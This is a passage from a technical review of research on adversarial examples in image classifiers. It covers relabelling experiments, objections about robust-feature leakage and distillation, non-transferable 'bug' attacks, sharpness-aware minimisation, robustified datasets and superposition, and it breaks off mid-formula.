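Random guessing would score 10 per cent on CIFAR-10. The baseline for Restricted ImageNet is less obvious, because 118 of its 203 original classes are dogs. If the test images keep those proportions, a model that always answered "dog" would score about 58 per cent. But neither relabelled training set would teach a model to favour that answer. Random targets are spread evenly over the nine classes, and fixed targets label all the dog images as another class, which makes that class the most common label.

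### Why fixed targets are the harder test

With random targets, what people see in an image has almost no relation to its new label. A model gains little by learning about ears or wings, so it must rely mainly on the faint patterns. With fixed targets, the visible content predicts the new label perfectly. A model could fit the whole training set by learning rules such as labeling anything that looks like a cat "deer", but those rules fail on ordinary images, so it would get every ordinary cat wrong.

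The fixed-target model partly learned this wrong rule. On ordinary test images, it gave the shifted label, such as "deer" for a cat, 16.2 per cent of the time and the correct label 43.7 per cent of the time. The faint patterns therefore influenced it more than the visible content did.

The artificial task with one coarse cue and 400 faint measurements shows how this can happen. Suppose an attacker shifts every input by 0.3 towards the opposite class and then swaps all the labels. The measurements now look exactly as they normally would for the new label, but the cue matches that label only 10 per cent of the time. The best classifier for this altered data therefore uses the measurements correctly but counts the cue as evidence for the opposite class. Its score is 0.3 × S − 2.20 × cue. On ordinary inputs it is still about 99.6 per cent accurate, because the measurements together outweigh the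 cue.

Ilyas and colleagues also repeated the experiment using an adversarially trained network to generate the perturbations. Attacks of this size rarely change such a network's prediction, so the perturbations should contain little evidence for the target. Models trained on the resulting images did much worse, with 25.2 per cent accuracy for random targets and 5.8 per cent for fixed ones. The fixed-target model gave ordinary images the shifted label 65.5 per cent of the time, so it had mostly learned the wrong rule. These results show that training on mislabelled images doesn't lead to good accuracy by itself, and that accuracy depends on what the perturbations contain.

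Researchers have used the CIFAR-10 test set so often that they might have unintentionally tuned their methods to it. To guard against this, Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of similar images, to test their original models trained on relabelled images. Accuracy was 55 per cent for random targets and 44 per cent for fixed ones.

### Leaks from robust features

An attack that mainly changes non-robust features can also slightly change robust ones. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, asked whether the new models might be learning from these small changes to robust features instead.

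In reply, Engstrom and colleagues gave an example of how a leak could arise. In their example, a feature equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can move it by at most 0.1. The feature is robust because an attack can't change its sign. Labels are also coded as 1 for "cat" and −1 for "dog". If the experimenter assigns labels at random, the average of label times feature is zero before the attack. The attack pushes each image's feature 0.1 towards its new label, which raises the average to 0.1. A model could learn this weak signal and use it to classify ordinary cats and dogs. With fixed targets, every cat is labelled "dog" and every dog "cat", so the average starts at −1 and the attack raises it only to −0.9. A model that used the feature would learn to associate it with the wrong animal.

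Goh measured the leak using the ten features of a robust linear classifier trained on CIFAR-10. Because the features were linear, he could calculate exactly how robust they were to changes of L2 length 0.25. He then trained another linear classifier on the relabelled images, using only those ten features. On ordinary images, it scored 23.5 per cent when the training targets were random and 6.81 per cent, which is worse than guessing, when they were fixed.

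Goh compared the 23.5 per cent with a total of 88 per cent, which matches the result for Restricted ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 total was 63.3 per cent, so the leak makes up a larger share of the accuracy than his comparison suggests. He also called his estimate a weak lower bound, since more complex robust features might leak more. The random-target result therefore probably overstates how much a model can learn from non-robust features alone. For fixed targets, Goh found no leak and concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the accuracy.

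Engstrom and colleagues also use the fixed-target result to answer Goh's objection about contaminated features, since a model with only those features to learn from would have failed on ordinary images. Goh was surprised that the experiment could distinguish contaminated features from useful ones built from many weak signals. The result shows that contaminated features can't be the whole explanation, though a network may still have some.

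### Learning from another model's mistakes

Another objection is that the relabelled images depend on a trained model and may indirectly pass on what it learned. Distillation means training one model to imitate another, usually by using the first model's outputs as labels. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, argued that the relabelling experiment is an indirect form of distillation and would work without any perturbations.

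Wallace trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, and it reached 63.1 per cent test accuracy. He ran it on all 50,000 training images and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong, labelled with its wrong answers. A new network trained only on these images, with no correct labels and no altered images, classified 49.7 per cent of ordinary test images correctly.

He got an even stranger result with two unrelated datasets. He trained a network to recognise MNIST digits, then had it label clothing images from FashionMNIST, so that a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on the mislabelled clothes recognised 91.04 per cent of real MNIST digits. When he rescaled the clothing images to match the average brightness and contrast of the digits, accuracy rose to 94.5 per cent.

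Engstrom and colleagues replied that this is largely their own hypothesis in different words. Their experiment also worked when the new model had a different architecture (a different arrangement of layers), so the new model could not have been copying the original's weights. It must have been learning the features the original uses. They suggested that Wallace's half-trained network might have associated green backgrounds with frogs and therefore called a horse on grass a frog. A new model trained on this mistake would also associate green with frogs, which would help it recognize real frogs. If the original model's mistakes came only from useless features, the new model would learn those features and do badly on ordinary images.

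They also disputed the idea that one can always reconstruct a model from enough examples of its answers. A few well-chosen points can determine a linear classifier, but deep networks are far more flexible. Other researchers had tried and failed to reconstruct a ResNet-18 from its answers to random noise.

Wallace's experiments show that good accuracy after training on wrong labels isn't enough to prove that perturbations carry signal. The information was in his choice of labels, since the original model picked each one by looking at the image. In the random-target experiment, the experimenters drew each label without looking at the image, so only the perturbation could connect the image to its label. His objection is therefore weaker against the relabelling experiment than it first appears. He is right, though, that the new model learns about the data only through what the original model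 had learned. An account based on superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, offers a different explanation for what the original model passes on.

### Why a perturbation can teach a new model

A linear classifier shows how a small perturbation can contain so much information. Suppose the classifier has two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and after training, its weights w equal the sum of all training images, each multiplied by its label. Under an L2 limit, the most effective attack moves an image a short distance along w or in the opposite direction, depending on the target, so every perturbation is a small multiple of w and combines information from the whole training set.

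Now suppose an experimenter attacks 50,000 images towards random targets, relabels them with those targets and trains a new classifier in the same way. If each image has length 1, the original images mostly cancel out in the sum because their new labels are random, leaving a total length of about √50,000 ≈ 224. The perturbations add up instead, because one that pushes towards −1 points against w, and multiplying it by its label of −1 makes it point along w. If each has length 0.02, together they contribute 50,000 × 0.02 = 1,000 in the direction of w. The new classifier's weights therefore point mostly along w, even though each image has changed by only 2 per cent of its length.

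Some of this reasoning extends to simple neural networks. In *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024) studied networks with one hidden layer, trained on examples at right angles to one another. They found that even perturbations of a few pixels contain enough information about the classes for a new network to learn from. Under mild conditions, the new network's decision boundary matches that of a network trained normally, except in certain regions.

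*Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (2024) drops the assumption that images are at right angles to one another, which does not hold for real images. It shows that, for any distribution of data, a wide enough network trained on the perturbations makes predictions that agree with those of a network trained on clean, correctly labelled examples. Kumano and colleagues consider two classes with random targets, keep the last layer's weights fixed and treat training as a continuous process instead of a series of steps.

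The networks in the relabelling experiment are much deeper, and some of what the original model had learned was clearly lost, since accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 95.3 to 63.3 per cent with random targets. The theory explains how a perturbation can pass on what a model has learned, but not whether that knowledge holds for new images. In the linear example, the new classifier would recover w even if w reflected accidents of the training set. The accuracy on new images shows that much of the knowledge is about the classes themselves.

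### Replications and medical images

In 2019 the online journal Distill invited other researchers to examine the experiments. Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) report in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that Goh and Nakkiran, both sceptical at first, each independently rewrote the relabelling experiment and got it to work. Nakkiran reproduced the fixed-target version under both L2 and max-norm limits and found that it worked easily with many settings. None of the invited researchers reported a failed replication.

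Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both versions on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. Accuracy with random targets was 62.0 per cent, close to the original 63.3. With fixed targets it was 33.4 per cent, about ten points below the original but more than three times the 10 per cent expected from guessing. The size of the fixed-target effect may therefore depend on the details of training, but the effect seems real.

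Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, extended the random-target experiment to medicine. They used five datasets from MedMNIST, a collection of small, standardised medical images:

- PathMNIST, which contains tissue slides
- PneumoniaMNIST, which contains chest X-rays
- OctMNIST, which contains retinal scans
- OrganSMNIST, which contains slices from CT scans
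- BreastMNIST, which contains ultrasound images

They shrank every image to 32 by 32 pixels and allowed each pixel to change by at most 4/255. They measured balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight however many images it has.

On all five datasets, the models trained on relabelled images scored well above chance. Balanced accuracy was 59.24 per cent on PathMNIST, where guessing would give 11 per cent, and 81.62 per cent on PneumoniaMNIST, where guessing would give 50. The models still beat chance when Mouton and colleagues doubled the perturbation limit to 8/255. However, they used only random targets, so leakage from robust features may account for some of this accuracy.

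They also trained models adversarially to see what happens when a model relies less on non-robust features. Balanced accuracy on ordinary images fell by 2 to 12 points, for instance from 88.55 to 76.08 per cent on PathMNIST. But when the researchers degraded the images with changes such as blur, noise and compression, the adversarially trained models did better than ordinary models on four of the five datasets, all except PneumoniaMNIST. They scored 45.78 per cent on degraded PathMNIST images, compared with 24.89 for ordinary models, and 60.90 per cent on degraded OctMNIST images, compared with 27.72.

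This suggests that patterns an attacker can reverse are often unreliable when image quality changes, a problem that may matter more in a hospital than a deliberate attack. The evidence is limited because the researchers degraded the images artificially and didn't test scans from other hospitals. They also didn't train the ordinary models on degraded images, which might have narrowed the gap.

### Transfer between architectures

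The relabelling experiment can also test the proxy-feature explanation of transfer. If adversarial examples fool a second model because it has learned the same non-robust features, they should transfer best to architectures that learn those features most easily.

Ilyas and colleagues trained networks of five architectures on the relabelled fixed-target images they had made with a ResNet-50. Each network's accuracy on ordinary images indicated how well its architecture could learn the ResNet-50's non-robust features. They then trained new networks of the same architectures on ordinary images and measured how often adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50 fooled these networks. The architectures that had learned more from the relabelled images were also easier to fool. The pattern held when the researchers counted an attack as successful only if the new network chose the attacker's target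 class.

This trend is better evidence than transfer alone, which the linear account of Goodfellow and colleagues can also explain. Two models with similar weights could share a weakness that has nothing to do with the classes, but learning that weakness wouldn't help them recognise ordinary images. Five architectures are a small sample, though, and those most like the original network might do well on both measures for other reasons. Nakkiran made adversarial examples that do not transfer, and a new model trained on them could not learn to classify ordinary images. Engstrom and colleagues added his dataset to their graph and found that it fitted the same trend.

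The feature account may also explain some earlier findings. Researchers had found that the directions in which different models are vulnerable overlap heavily, and Ilyas and colleagues suggest that these directions correspond to shared non-robust features. Researchers had also found single patterns that fool a model when added to many different images. Some of these patterns look meaningless to people, yet models depend on them to classify ordinary images.

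### Removing non-robust features from the data

The relabelling experiment shows that models can learn from non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues also tried removing those features from the training images to see whether ordinary training would then produce a robust model. Nobody can list a photograph's non-robust features and delete them, so the researchers used an adversarially trained network to choose what to keep.

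Just before its final layer, such a network represents an image as a list of numbers, which the final layer combines into class scores. Ilyas and colleagues treated these numbers as the network's features. For each training image x, they picked another training image at random and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 steps until its list of numbers closely matched that of x. They gave the result the label of x. In symbols, if g(x) is the list of numbers for x, they looked for an image z that minimises

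‖g(z) − g(x)‖₂.

The starting image was chosen at random, so its own features should not predict the new label. The new image should therefore contain the features of x that the robust network uses, and little else that helps with classification. This assumes that the adjustment doesn't also bring in other features of x, an assumption the researchers couldn't check directly.

They then trained a new network on this robustified dataset without any attacks. As a control, they built a similar dataset using the features of an ordinary network. The table gives the results on CIFAR-10's original test images.

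| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, L2 limit 0.25 | Robust accuracy, L2 limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on ordinary images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training on ordinary images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary training on robustified images | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary training on images built from an ordinary network's features | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

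Ordinary training on the robustified images produced a fairly robust network, while ordinary training on the control dataset produced almost no robustness. To check that the attack wasn't too weak, the researchers tried up to 2,500 steps of projected gradient descent and a different attack method, but robust accuracy at the 0.25 limit never fell by more than two points. Results were similar when they built the robustified images from random noise instead of from other training images.

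The control's images mostly look like the random pictures they started from, so their labels seem wrong to people. A network trained on them still classified 87.68 per cent of ordinary test images correctly, much better than in the relabelling experiment. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since the control's method doesn't limit how much pixel values can change.

The robustified model was still far less robust than the adversarially trained one. At the 0.25 limit, its robust accuracy was 77.33 per cent on its training images, 62.49 per cent on new robustified images and about 48 per cent on ordinary test images. Part of the shortfall therefore came from overfitting, and a similar part came from differences between robustified and ordinary images.

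Ilyas and colleagues concluded that vulnerability is partly a property of the dataset and that ordinary training doesn't always produce it. Engstrom and colleagues went further, calling the robustified dataset a counterexample to any claim that a standard component, such as an architecture or training algorithm, makes a model vulnerable regardless of its training data. But the experimenters needed a robust network to build the dataset, and they needed adversarial training to get that network. The experiment therefore shows that robustness can pass from one model to another through images, but not that cleaner data would make adversarial training unnecessary.

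The claim also depends on the size of the attack. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026, their robustified model had a clean accuracy of 84.5 per cent and a robust accuracy of 42.2 per cent against changes of up to 3/255 per pixel. At 8/255, its robust accuracy was 2.0 per cent, compared with 61.6 per cent for an adversarially trained model.

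## Which adversarial examples does the explanation leave out?

The relabelling experiment shows that standard attacks add patterns that a new model can learn from. It doesn't show whether every adversarial example works this way. Nakkiran showed in 2019 that some do not, and later researchers tried to count how many.

### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

An ordinary attack follows the gradient towards a target class, so it is likely to pick up real features of that class. Planes usually appear against a blue sky, for instance, so an attack that turns a dog into a "plane" may make the picture slightly bluer. Nakkiran wanted an attack that left such features alone. He trained ten extra networks, f₁ to f₁₀, with the same architecture as the network f under attack but different random starting values. For an image x with the correct label y and a target class t, his attack looked for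 the allowed change δ that minimises

L(f, x + δ, t) + the average over i of L(fᵢ, x + δ, y).

The first term is small when the attacked network predicts t, and the second when the other ten networks still predict y. A pattern that makes every network trained on CIFAR-10 predict "plane" would reduce the first term but increase the second, which steers the attack away from it.

He then tested the results on a newly trained network that was not among the ten. He also repeated the fixed-target relabelling experiment, in which every image gets the label of the next class on the list. The last two columns show how models trained on the relabelled images classified ordinary ones.

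| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Fools a new network into the same class | Correct label after relabelled training | Shifted label after relabelled training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 8/255 per pixel | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, 8/255 per pixel | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, L2 limit 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 limit 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

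His examples almost always fooled the network they were made to attack but almost never worked on others. A model trained on them learned to match the images' visible content to the wrong labels. Crawford and colleagues later called such examples adversarial bugs, meaning that they exploit a quirk of one trained model without changing any feature that predicts labels in the data. The table also shows that the signal in ordinary attacks varies. With the per-pixel limit, even the ordinary attack produced a model that gave the shifted label more often than the correct one.

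Nakkiran also built a task in which, he argued, the data contain no non-robust features. Each image is entirely black (−1) or entirely white (+1), apart from pixel noise of at most 0.1, and 10 per cent of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier can tell black from white even if an attacker changes every pixel by up to 0.9. But when he trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9 per cent of the labels, a change of 0.01 per pixel was enough to flip its answer on almost every test image. The network was robust after one pass through the data and became vulnerable later, as it bent its decision boundary around individual images to fit the wrong labels. The experiment produced, in a real network, the kind of overfitting that Tanay and Griffin had in mind.

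In the abstract of their 2019 paper, Ilyas and colleagues attribute adversarial examples "directly" to non-robust features. In their reply to Nakkiran, they say only that such features are at least partly responsible, and they accept the black and white squares as a demonstration that overfitting can cause adversarial examples too. His experiments don't contradict their main claim that fixing bugs won't be enough.

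His construction proves that bugs exist, but he had to add a second term to the attack to find them. Without that term, the attack mostly found features, which somewhat supports the proxy-feature explanation. Transfer and the drop in accuracy from adversarial training are weaker evidence, since shared flaws could explain transfer and a regularising effect could explain the drop. The relabelling experiment is much harder to explain with bugs alone. The evidence suggests that ordinary attacks mostly exploit features and sometimes exploit bugs, but it doesn't establish the proportion.

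### Counting bugs in ordinary attacks

Crawford and colleagues tried to measure that proportion in 2026. Like Nakkiran's method, theirs uses retrained copies of the attacked model, but only to examine the results of an ordinary attack. They train four copies, changing only the random seed. If an attack alters a real feature of the data, the copies should respond to it too, because they will have learned the same feature, whereas an attack that exploits a quirk of one network should hardly change the copies' answers.

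To turn this into a number, they average the class probabilities from the four copies and compare the averages before and after the attack. They use the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. The score is

(distance between the copies' outputs on the original and attacked image) ÷ (average distance between their outputs on ordinary images of the two classes).

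Suppose an attack makes a model classify an image of a cat as a dog. A score of 1 means the copies' outputs changed as much as they would if a real dog had replaced the cat. A score near zero means their outputs barely changed. Crawford and colleagues report how many successful attacks score below 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10.

These are strict cut-offs. With two classes and the usual square-root form of the distance, a score of 0.05 corresponds to the copies' confidence in "cat" falling from 98 to about 96 per cent. If their confidence fell to 60 per cent, the score would be a little under 0.5, but they would still answer "cat". An attack that scores above the cut-off has therefore changed something the copies respond to, but it hasn't necessarily fooled them.

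They checked the measure in two ways. First, they rebuilt Nakkiran's non-transferable examples and trained new models on them. These models classified only 11.3 per cent of ordinary images correctly with random targets and 7.8 per cent with fixed ones, far below the models trained on ordinary attacks. Second, they altered attacked images with the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes they had used in training, which teach a network features that survive such alterations. After an ordinary attack at 16/255, 95.1 per cent of the altered images kept the target label. For the non-transferable attacks, only 3.9 per cent did and 85.7 per cent returned to the correct label, which suggests that small alterations easily disrupt adversarial bugs.

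The main results come from ResNet-50 networks trained on CIFAR-10. In this table, "low-scoring" means a score below 0.05, and the percentages cover only successful attacks.

| Limit per pixel | Standard network: robust accuracy | Standard network: low-scoring attacks | Adversarially trained network: robust accuracy | Adversarially trained network: low-scoring attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 51.4% | – | – |
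| 3/255 | 3.7% | 32.3% | 83.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 10.4% | 78.8% | 29.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.1% | 61.6% | 26.1% |
| 16/255 | 0.7% | – | 14.2% | 18.1% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 1.4% | 2.3% |

About half of the successful attacks on the standard network at 1/255 look like bugs, and almost none do at 8/255. Crawford and colleagues conclude that bugs often need smaller changes than features do, and that an attacker allowed larger changes mainly uses features. With adversarial training, the same pattern appears at larger changes. The researchers found a similar trend on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, where the low-scoring share for a standard ResNet-18 fell from 22.3 per cent at 3/255 to 0.6 per cent at 8/255.

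The percentages are easy to misread because few attacks succeed at the smallest limit. As a share of all test images, low-scoring attacks on the standard CIFAR-10 network rise from roughly 15 per cent at 1/255 to about 30 per cent at 3/255, then fall to about 10 per cent at 5/255. The 0.1 per cent at 8/255 doesn't mean that bugs are rare at that size, since any bug within reach at 1/255 is still within reach at 8/255. The standard attack keeps following the gradient and adds features of the target class as it goes. At the same limit of 8/255, Nakkiran's attack found a non-transferable example for nearly every image tested, though on a smaller network. The count therefore reflects what a standard attack tends to find, and a model may have many more bugs.

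### Removing bugs without changing features

If bugs and features are separate weaknesses, a defence might fix one and leave the other alone. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method designed to help models do well on new data, appears to do this. Ordinary training looks for weights w with a low average loss. SAM looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss, by minimising the average of

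max over ‖ε‖ < ρ of L(w + ε, x, y),

where ε is a small change to the weights and ρ limits its size. The formula resembles adversarial training, except that the worst-case change applies to the weights instead of the image. The result is a network in a flat region of the loss, where small changes to the weights do little harm.

Wei, Zhu and Zhang (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness*, reported that SAM makes networks more robust than standard training does, without lowering their clean accuracy. They suggested it as a lower-compute substitute for adversarial training in some settings. A later paper speculated that SAM works similarly to adversarial training, by leading networks to learn more robust features.

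Crawford and colleagues tested this idea on CIFAR-10. With SAM, robust accuracy at 1/255 rose from 66.5 to 79.1 per cent. The share of successful attacks scoring below 0.05 fell from 51.4 to 9.2 per cent at 1/255 and from 32.3 to 8.0 per cent at 3/255. To check whether the features had also become more robust, they used an attack that searches for the smallest successful change. They computed its gradient from the copies but judged its success on the original network, so the attack had to exploit something the networks shared.

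| Training | Average change needed, L2 length | Average change needed, largest change to any pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.38 | 0.013 (about 3/255) |
| SAM | 0.38 | 0.013 (about 3/255) |
| Adversarial | 1.61 | 0.051 (about 13/255) |

SAM left the features as fragile as before, while adversarial training made them about four times harder to change. On SVHN, the L2 figures were 0.65 for standard training, 0.59 for SAM and 1.03 for adversarial training.

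SAM seems to remove weaknesses like the useless, heavily weighted input in the artificial task, which the classifier could lose without becoming less accurate, and to keep useful but fragile evidence. This would explain why SAM doesn't reduce accuracy and why its benefit is so limited. At 5/255, the SAM network and the standard one both had a robust accuracy of 0.7 per cent.

Crawford and colleagues link bugs to sharpness more directly with plots of the loss around individual attacked images. The loss formed a narrow dip around a bug, but around an attack that changed features it curved about as gently as around an ordinary image. The plots cover only a few examples. The four copies were trained with SAM too, so some of the rise in scores could come from the copies resembling one another more closely. But the higher robust accuracy at 1/255 doesn't depend on the copies, so at least some of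 the weakness did go away.

### Could the copies share a blind spot?

All of these counts assume that when retrained copies agree, they are responding to a feature of the data. But the copies also share an architecture and a training procedure, and either could cause them to make the same mistakes.

One check is whether attacks also transfer between networks with different architectures. In *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022) compared 69 ImageNet classifiers with similar accuracy. For each pair, they attacked both networks with perturbations of up to 8/255 and measured how often an attack on one fooled the other, counting only images that both had classified correctly. Their similarity score is the natural logarithm of that percentage. Between copies of the same network trained from different random starts, the score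 was 4.23 for ResNet-50 and 4.21 for ViT-S, a small vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and relates them to one another. These scores mean that about two-thirds of attacks transferred. The average across the 69 architectures was 2.73, or about 15 per cent of attacks for a typical pair.

Training also matters. When Hwang and colleagues kept the architecture but changed how they trained it, for instance by altering the images or the type of supervision, the scores were 3.27 and 3.44, or about 26 and 31 per cent. Four identical copies are therefore an easy test, because many of the changes that affect them would not affect a different network.

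Different architectures may rely on different real features, so those changes aren't necessarily blind spots. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) show in *Neural Anisotropy Directions* how strongly an architecture can prefer some features over others. They made artificial datasets of 10,000 small images in which a single pattern identified the class and everything else was noise. Only the pattern differed between datasets, so in principle they were all equally easy. Most of the convolutional networks they tried fitted nearly all the training images but did well on new ones only for certain patterns. Even DenseNet, a large network, failed on many datasets that logistic regression could handle.

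Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that they could identify which directions an architecture is biased towards before training it. They gave the network random weights many times, computed the gradient of its output with respect to the pixels each time, and found the directions in which those gradients tended to be largest. These directions also affected what a ResNet-18 learned from real photographs. The researchers added a faint artificial pattern that revealed the class to every CIFAR-10 training image. When the pattern lay along a direction with large gradients, the network relied on it and did badly on ordinary test images. When it lay along one of the directions with the smallest gradients, the network largely ignored it and learned to classify ordinary images almost as well as usual.

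So architecture influences which of the available features a network learns. It is less clear whether architecture can also create a weakness that has no basis in the data. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) describes a recent hypothesis that these preferred directions persist throughout training. If they do, copies of a network could all remain oversensitive to the same direction even where it carries no information about the class. But with random weights, moving along a preferred direction is as likely to raise the "dog" score as to lower it. For all the copies to move towards the same wrong class, something must have fixed the sign of that effect, and the training images are the obvious candidate.

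The argument still has a gap because all four copies are trained on the same images. A chance pattern in those 50,000 images could push every copy the same way without helping to classify new ones. The relabelling check helps, since models trained on ordinary attacks do classify new images, but it compares those attacks with examples designed not to transfer. A more direct test would sort ordinary attacks by their scores, train a separate model on each group and see which models work on new images. Using copies with different architectures, trained on separate halves of the data, would help rule out shared chance patterns.

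Crawford and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits, saying that bugs and features probably lie on a continuum and that the assumption may fail where results vary a lot between training runs. How far a weakness spreads across architectures may also depend on training. *Defense That Attacks* (2025), a study of 36 adversarially trained convolutional networks and vision transformers, suggests that the robust features they learn may create weaknesses common to many architectures. If the copies don't respond to an attack, it probably exploits a quirk of one network. A feature of the data is often the most likely explanation when they do respond, but the score alone can't establish it.

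### Features that only some training methods use

The four copies also share the goal of predicting labels. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked what happens when that goal changes. They argued that a truly useful feature, such as one people use, should help many kinds of learner, and that a feature useful only to classifiers might be just a shortcut.

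They compared supervised learning, which uses labels, with three self-supervised methods, which learn from images without labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar outputs for altered versions of the same picture. Masked image modelling hides parts of a picture and trains a network to fill them in, and diffusion models learn to remove added noise. To test what a self-supervised network has learned, researchers usually freeze it and train a linear classifier on its outputs.

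Li and colleagues built two versions of each dataset with the feature-matching method of Ilyas and colleagues. The robust set contained features from an adversarially trained supervised network, and the non-robust set contained features from a standard one. They trained models with all four learning methods on each version and tested them on ordinary images. Relative usefulness is the resulting accuracy divided by the accuracy the same method reaches when trained on ordinary images. The overall score is meant to measure a feature's worst result across the four methods.

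| Dataset | Robust features | Non-robust features |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.791 | 0.307 |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) | 0.672 | 0.134 |

For supervised learning alone, the Tiny-ImageNet scores were 0.880 for robust features and 0.645 for non-robust ones, a much smaller difference. The non-robust features lost most of their usefulness only when models were trained without labels. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training, not real features.

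The details of the experiment support the second half of that conclusion better than the first. The images in the non-robust set are ordinary photographs with a change of L2 length at most 0.5. A self-supervised network therefore trains on almost the same pictures as the originals, without labels that would help it learn the faint change. The linear classifier then has to learn from labels that match only that change. A low score shows that the frozen network didn't pass the change on in a usable form, but the change could still predict the class.

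The way such a network is trained gives good reason to expect it to drop the pattern. Filling in missing patches mainly rewards a network for getting the bulk of the picture right, and a pattern too faint to see contributes very little to that. Contrastive learning trains a network to ignore any detail that changes with cropping or recolouring. Supervised training, by contrast, rewards the use of any detail that helps predict the label, however faint.

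Li and colleagues also ran the test in the other direction, extracting non-robust features from self-supervised networks trained on CIFAR-10. Features from a contrastive network gave 60.02 per cent accuracy with another contrastive network, but only 18.71 per cent with supervised learning. Features from a diffusion model gave 31.08 per cent with another diffusion model and between 14 and 18 per cent with the other methods. So each method seems to learn faint patterns of its own. The exception was masked image modelling, whose features were about as useful to contrastive learning (21.65 per cent) as to masked modelling itself (22.19 per cent).

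Adversarial examples transferred well between three supervised architectures but poorly between training methods, even when the architecture was the same. This difference is partly due to how the researchers set up the attack. In one test, an attack on the contrastive training goal lowered the accuracy of a classifier built on a contrastive network only from 78.51 to 70.31 per cent. A simpler attack, which pushed the network's internal representation away from the original, lowered it to 33.20 per cent. Li and colleagues accept that the distinction between methods is not absolute.

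These features are "real" in the sense that the proxy-feature explanation requires, because the relabelling results show that they predict labels in new images. They don't have to be useful for every purpose, and the explanation already includes the claim that people don't use them. The study does undermine the idea that non-robust features belong to a dataset regardless of which model learns from it, since a faint pattern makes a model vulnerable only if the model's training favoured using that pattern.

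### Why robustified data stops protecting a model

The same issue arises with robustified images. If non-robust features were the only problem, ordinary training on these images should give a network about as robust as the one that supplied the features. In the replication by Crawford and colleagues, however, robust accuracy fell to 9.3 per cent at 5/255 and to 2.0 per cent at 8/255, against 61.6 per cent for adversarial training.

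A better attack algorithm accounts for little of this. Li and colleagues used AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that is harder to resist than projected gradient descent alone. At 4/255, it lowered the robust accuracy of a supervised network trained on robustified images from 14.35 to 12.37 per cent. The size of the allowed change and the way researchers train on the images matter far more. With an L2 limit of 0.5, robust accuracy was 8.24 per cent when Li and colleagues trained on the images as they were and 19.49 per cent when they randomly flipped and cropped them, while clean accuracy rose by only four points.

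Li and colleagues trained a contrastive network on robustified images, and its robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 was 0.23 per cent. They took this as evidence that robust features are not enough to make a model robust. In their view, vulnerability comes from the model as well as the data, so developers can't remove all of it by cleaning up the data and need to address the model too.

Crawford and colleagues tested this with a network trained on the images. If the images contain only robust features and the remaining weakness lies in the model, most successful attacks on the network should be bugs. But only 6.4 per cent of successful attacks scored below 0.05 at 8/255, and 22.6 per cent did at 5/255. Bugs therefore account for some of the gap, but in most cases the copies responded to the change. They concluded that the network had gone back to using non-robust features.

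To examine those features, the researchers repeated the robustifying procedure, using the network trained on robustified images as the source. The new images looked like the random pictures they had started from, much as images built from a standard network's features do. If the source network had kept the robust features, the new images should have looked like the classes on their labels, as the first set did.

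Non-robust features can return because the images don't determine how a network will process them. A robustified picture of a dog has a visible nose and ears, but a network can still recognise these by adding up many tiny differences in brightness. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features are small, predictive parts of robust ones, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. Adversarial training penalises a network for relying on such a part in a fragile way, but ordinary training on clean pictures doesn't.

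The second reading fits the evidence better, but it relies on the same measure and so on the same assumption about copies. Robustified images may also carry faint traces of the network that generated them. All the copies would learn those traces, and an attack that altered the traces would look like a change to a feature, even though ordinary photographs may contain nothing like them.

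## Does the cause lie in the data or inside the network?

Training images don't determine how a network will process them, so some researchers have looked for the cause of vulnerability in how networks represent what they learn. Some propose that networks squeeze too many features into too little space, others that fragile features are pieces of meaningful ones, and others that networks accept far too wide a range of images as examples of each class. Some of these ideas are compatible with the proxy-feature explanation.

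### How slight activations add up

Each layer of a network turns an image into a list of numbers, which are the image's coordinates in a space with one dimension per number. Researchers often assume that a feature such as "whiskers" corresponds to a direction in this space. An image's position is then the sum of its active features' directions, each multiplied by how active the feature is. To read a feature, the network measures how far the image's position lies along that feature's direction.

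If all the directions are at right angles, no feature affects the reading of another. But a space with n dimensions has room for only n such directions. A network can store more features only by letting their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. The reading for feature j is then

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (fᵢ · fⱼ),

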